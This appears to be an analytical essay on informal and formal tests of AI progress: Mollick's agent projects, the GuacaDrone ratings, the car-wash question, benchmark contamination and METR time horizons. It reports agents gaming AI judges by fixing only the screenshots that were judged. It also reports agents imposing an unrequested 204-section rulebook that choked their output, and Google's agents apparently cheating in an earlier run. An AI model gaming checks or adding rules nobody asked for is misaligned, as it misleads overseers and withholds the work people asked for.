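He said the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had handed it in at the end of a semester. But some of the infrastructure it relied on did not exist yet, and he did not know how well Fable would handle sales and marketing. He thought the idea might work if a person put in a few hours a week. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. No customer had the chance to buy, so the test shows that Fable can write a plausible plan but not whether it could earn $20,000.

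The third task was to recreate a famously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted a version that was fun and taught people about poetry. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works, annotated the poems with Auden's own published comments, and used other agents to criticise the writing and check the facts.

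Fable needed several rounds of feedback. Its first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog". The next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Later, when he asked why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

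Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. He thought it would have taken people months to make. He was unsure whether the problems with the early versions came from Fable's taste or his own instructions. The prompt explains some of them, since "fun" could mean bells to one person and good prose to another, but not why Fable ignored Auden's views on a site about Auden's course.

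Fable's habit of adding material caused trouble in other projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) describes Mollick's tests with an original research paper and a large collection of 3D worlds in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章*. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. But Fable responded to each criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

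For the 3D worlds, Fable directed teams of agents that drew, wrote code and reviewed the results. The teams built 328 worlds in the first two days. The quality was uneven, and three teams had separately made a cyclone of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told them to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

The agents took "polish" to mean that a new version must beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges on 12 screenshots. Teams began fixing only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and made the reviews stricter, and by the next morning the agents had written a rulebook of 84 sections. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words. Getting a new world approved took three stages and about a day, and the number of worlds added daily fell from hundreds to about a dozen.

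Mollick caused part of that fall by telling the teams to stop building, but he had not asked for the rulebook. He had Fable assemble a separate team to act as outside consultants, and after their changes output rose to more than 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place. None of the many AI reviewers had checked whether the process as a whole had become too long. Mollick, who teaches business, was familiar with this failing in people, and he admitted that his vague instruction had started it.

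In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the educational technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) found Mollick's account convincing if Mollick is honest, which he thought was a fair assumption. He added that he could not afford to try any of it. The 3D project alone involved about 25,000 agent tasks, by Claude's own estimate. Readers can visit the finished websites, but few could repeat the work to see whether it usually turns out so well.

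### Long-form fiction

Mollick's most persistent complaint is about long-form fiction. In April 2026 he asked GPT-5.5 to invent a tabletop roleplaying game, simulate people playing it, and revise the rules accordingly. The single prompt produced a 101-page illustrated book. He liked the setting and thought the rules appeared to make sense, although simulated play can't show whether real players will get bored.

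The prose had faults Mollick had seen in every generation of models. The ideas were overcomplicated and never led to a fully satisfying result, the metaphors were odd, and all the characters spoke in the same clipped way. One of his examples is "weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds". He also noted frequent use of the uncanny and of the name Mara. He wrote that a single ornate sentence can be "cool once", but a whole book of them is exhausting.

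Short writing tests can miss the problem because a reader of the 47-word paragraph meets each model's favourite tricks only once, when they may still seem fresh. Only someone who reads a hundred pages, or many short pieces by the same model, will grow tired of them. Mollick's complaint is more credible because he reads a great deal of AI writing and made it in an otherwise enthusiastic review. It is still one reader's taste, apart from details anyone could count, such as Mara.

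### GuacaDrone

Mollick took more care to account for chance when he tested how models rate a dubious business idea, a company called GuacaDrone that would deliver guacamole by drone. In November 2025 he gave several models a short pitch and asked each of them ten times to rate the company's viability from 1 to 10. Each model gave consistent ratings, but the ratings differed widely between models.

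Mollick would have given the idea a 2 at most, but every model rated it higher. Grok called it a great idea and Microsoft Copilot gave an excited response, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave more sceptical ones.

The repetition matters because a single rating reflects chance as well as a model's typical rating. Suppose two models both average 5, with ratings that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a tester asks each model once, their ratings will differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that one model tends to give higher ratings. If the tester asks each model ten times, a gap that large between their averages will appear less than once in a thousand tries.

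Asking a model ten times also shows how much its answers vary. If one model's ratings run from 6 to 8 and another's from 3 to 5, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If both run from 2 to 9, the tester learns little about which model is more generous. Mollick could easily repeat the question because each answer was a number between 1 and 10, whereas ten travel-time maps would have taken days to make and longer to check.

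Repetition cannot show which rating is right. A model that answers 8 every time is consistent but, in Mollick's view of the guacamole business, wrong. Ten ratings of one pitch also don't establish that a model is generous in general, because Grok may just rate drone pitches highly. Mollick would have needed to test many other pitches, including some good ones, to find out.

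## Do the tests overstate progress?

Mollick's posts give the impression that AI is improving quickly at almost everything. Most of the results behind that impression come from single runs that he chose and judged himself, and critics have found several reasons to distrust such evidence.

People are more likely to post impressive results than dull ones. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They asked how many attempts it took to write the prompt and how many retries the agents needed. The same questions apply to Mollick's projects. If he tried thirty projects on a new model and ten on its predecessor, he would have about three times as many successes to describe even if the two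 models were equally good. He also publishes failures, such as the joyless first version of the Auden course, so deliberate concealment is unlikely. But readers still don't know how many projects he dropped because nothing interesting happened.

Mollick also changes his tasks. His March 2026 post *The Shape of the Thing* showed otter pictures from 2022 to 2025, then switched to video because the pictures were nearly perfect. He asked a new video model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for a documentary about how otters view the Otter Test, and published the first result. He found it "pretty perfect" apart from one mispronunciation. No older model had attempted the same documentary, so the clip shows that ByteDance's model is good but not how much better it is than earlier ones. Mollick has to replace tasks that every model passes, but he could also run each new task on an old model, as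 he did with the harbour town.

The otter pictures have no scale either. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick's March post, published in the Substack newsletter splained, dismisses them as too subjective and asks how steady improvement would look different from exponential improvement. A row of pictures can't show the difference. Publishing the results does at least let other people check them. One reader of One Useful Thing noticed that an image GPT-5.5 made for the April review had the year 3800 in the wrong place, in a town history that was supposed to end in 3000.

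Even a fair demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, which matters more to some users than others. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that someone who checks every result can discard the bad half of a model's work, but a company that sends the work straight to customers can't accept a 50% failure rate. Mollick checks his results, so he may find a model very useful even if a bank or hospital could not leave it unsupervised.

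### The car wash question

The reader who argued that the Otter Test misses the gap between producing something and understanding it had tried a different test. In it, the user says their car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the short distance makes walking sound sensible.

In March 2026 the reader asked 12 systems this question in 29 runs, starting a new chat each time and counting only the first answer. The reader reported on One Useful Thing that six runs passed and ten failed outright, but did not explain the other 13. The reader later referred to all 29 runs as failures.

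Another reader then tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both answers were to drive. Claude's was "Drive. It's raining." A third reader objected that this was a failure, since rain is not the reason. If both answers count as passes, they are some evidence of improvement, because two passes would happen only about 4% of the time at March's pass rate of 21%. But the 12 systems probably differed widely, and the best of them may have passed in March too. Someone else had seen the question a few weeks earlier and suspected that it was in the newest models' training data.

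The question tests whether a model notices a requirement the user never mentions, which no otter picture could reveal. It is also easy to repeat and fairly easy to mark. But it is only one question, and AI abilities form a jagged frontier, so a model that fails it may still solve much harder problems. A tester who wanted to rule out memorised answers could change the errand, for instance to getting new tyres for the car at a garage across the street.

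### Famous prompts and contamination

The same suspicion applies to the otter and to Willison's pelican on a bicycle. In February 2026, Willison (2026) posted Elon Musk's review of a pelican drawn by Claude Opus. Musk, whose company makes the rival model Grok, complained that nothing connected the pedals to the rear wheel and that both of the pelican's legs were on the same side.

At least one head of an AI company knows the pelican test well enough to criticise the bicycle frame. That gives labs a reason to train for it, but it is not evidence that any lab has deliberately trained a model on pelicans or otters. Accidental contamination is more likely, since both testers publish their prompts beside the results and other people copy them. A tester could check for deliberate training or accidental contamination by also asking for a heron on a scooter. If the pelicans were much better than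 the herons, training on pelicans would be a likely explanation.

Labs could train models for formal tests too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses, has a published description of every task, sorted by how long the task takes a person. Many of those that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are exercises in cybersecurity or machine learning. A lab could write or buy practice material on the same subjects without seeing the tasks themselves. Mollick can replace a prompt that labs have trained for in a minute, whereas METR has to build new tasks and pay people to attempt them.

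### Are the gains exponential?

In the March post, Mollick followed the otters with charts of four benchmarks and said that most graphs of AI ability show the same exponential curve. The best models scored 94% on one of them, GPQA, a set of science questions he calls his old favourite. The others were GDPval, a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and a collection of logic puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench.

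The splained critic replied that all four are percentages, which cannot keep growing exponentially because they stop at 100. The curve Mollick fitted to GDPval doubled every 237 days and, by the critic's calculation, would pass 100% around 21 April 2026. GPT-5.5, which came out that month, scored 84.9%. On GPQA, the eight newest models all fell below Mollick's curve. The critic thought a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, would fit the charts better, and concluded that the charts were evidence against continuing exponential improvement. Mollick had conceded in a post on X that the improvement was technically logistic. In the newsletter he said only that there were few signs of a slowdown until models reached the maximum score.

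The critic is right about the curves, but the conclusion about AI doesn't follow. Suppose each new model triples the odds of a correct answer. Starting from odds of one to nine, or 10%, the scores would be:

| Model | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 9 | 10% | – |
| Second | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 |
| Third | 9 to 9 | 50% | 25 |
| Fourth | 27 to 9 | 75% | 25 |
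| Fifth | 81 to 9 | 90% | 15 |
| Sixth | 243 to 9 | 96% | 6 |

Each model in this example improves on the last by the same factor, yet the scores level off. Any percentage score must level off near 100, whether the underlying ability is growing steadily, speeding up or slowing down. Levelling off well below 100 would be better evidence of a slowdown. Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to providing that evidence, since no model on Mollick's chart had reached 40% and the critic thought a straight line fitted the scores about as well as Mollick's curve. But nine scores are too few to decide between the line and the curve.

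### What METR's time horizons add

A time horizon has no maximum, because there is always a longer task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance falls to 50%. It reflects the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

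METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. It rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it also notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data could put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. A later slowdown therefore can't be ruled out from the trend so far.

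In practice the measure had a ceiling, set by METR's supply of long tasks, which METR put at 16 hours in May 2026. When Mollick reported in October that the benchmark had reached its limit, he said other studies suggested the true figure might be 17 weeks of work or more. A month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the 27-hour result on METR's harder tasks. Seventeen 40-hour weeks are 680 hours, about 25 times as long. Different tasks can give very different horizons, so both figures could be right, but on METR's evidence the figure Mollick cited was far too high as a general description of what AI can do.

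Mollick's claim about the direction of progress is better supported. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. This trend is also more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

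None of this validates the otter test, the Auden course or any other single test. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models could become ten times better at those tasks without improving at fiction. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

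METR's November report also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The poor results on these tasks fit Mollick's experience with the crowdfunding data, where GPT-5.5 handled the statistics well but chose a dull hypothesis.

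Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam used other benchmark scores to extend METR's measure to September 2026, and estimated that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes suggested by OpenAI's internal data, and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes suggested by Google's.

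The size of that gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and real work includes some jobs that nobody could finish. If a quarter of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, no model could succeed at 80% of them, however short they were. METR (2026) similarly warns that if faulty tasks held every score to 98%, every model would appear to have a horizon of zero at 99% reliability. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon, or one of Mollick's successful projects, as a forecast of how models will perform on ordinary work.

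### Gains that easy prompts hide

Informal tests can also understate progress, because a person whose usual requests already get good answers will see little difference when a better model arrives. In April 2026 a reader told Mollick on One Useful Thing that improvement was "clearly decelerating". The reader argued that early 2025 had brought the first agents, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and the first version of Claude Code, whereas the way most people worked with AI had barely changed for nearly six months. Progress may well have felt slower, but new products are a poor measure of ability.

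The otter test had the same limitation once every leading model could draw the otter. Models might still have improved in how often their first attempt succeeded, but Mollick's habit of showing the best of four images hid this. They might also have become cheaper, which a picture can't show. In Mollick's October charts, the cost of a correct answer on GPQA falls 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. Because the same result now costs much less, this partly answers the splained critic's suspicion that scores rise mainly because companies spend more on each answer. Spending does matter for the highest scores, since the leading entry on Pencil Puzzle Bench cost $8.08 per attempt and a weaker one cost $0.28.

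### More rigorous informal tests

Kapoor and Narayanan do not want people to dismiss demonstrations like Google's. They and their co-authors use the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, realistic task that an experimenter runs once and then describes. They argue that benchmarks can't cover such tasks, partly because of cost, and that open-world evaluations can provide valuable evidence if they follow better rules.

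Their criticisms of Google show what those rules might be. Google's "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. Google said that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but did not define what counted as intervention. Its agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, and the team then added safeguards and started again. Student operating systems are easy to find online, yet Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied one. It also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan gave Google credit for disclosing the cost, $916.92.

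Mollick already follows some of these rules. For instance, he counted his prompts for the GPT-5.5 crowdfunding paper and put every harbour town online. For a project like the isochrone map, a full report would also include the agents' logs, the cost and the number of failed attempts. Publishing these would take him little extra work, and other people could then look for errors he missed.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) offers another approach. In February 2026 one of its researchers chose three tasks that staff had actually done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it. A task counted as complete only if the researcher would use the result in practice. The researcher then published forecasts of when AI would succeed on its first try, allowing two rounds of comments for the article:

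| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | When success becomes an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

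This is still one person's judgment of very few attempts. But the tasks and the standard for success were fixed before the next models appeared, so the researcher can't switch to a task that makes the models look better. The forecasts also have dates, so they can be proven wrong. If a forecaster gives many such events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. If far more do, AI is improving faster than the forecaster expected.

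The forecasts assumed that by the end of 2026 models would manage tasks about a day long half the time, which already looks too cautious. METR's 27-hour horizon is more than three eight-hour working days, and the researcher had guessed that rebuilding the website would take a person several days. Repeating the three tasks on current models would show whether the longer horizon has made any difference to this job.
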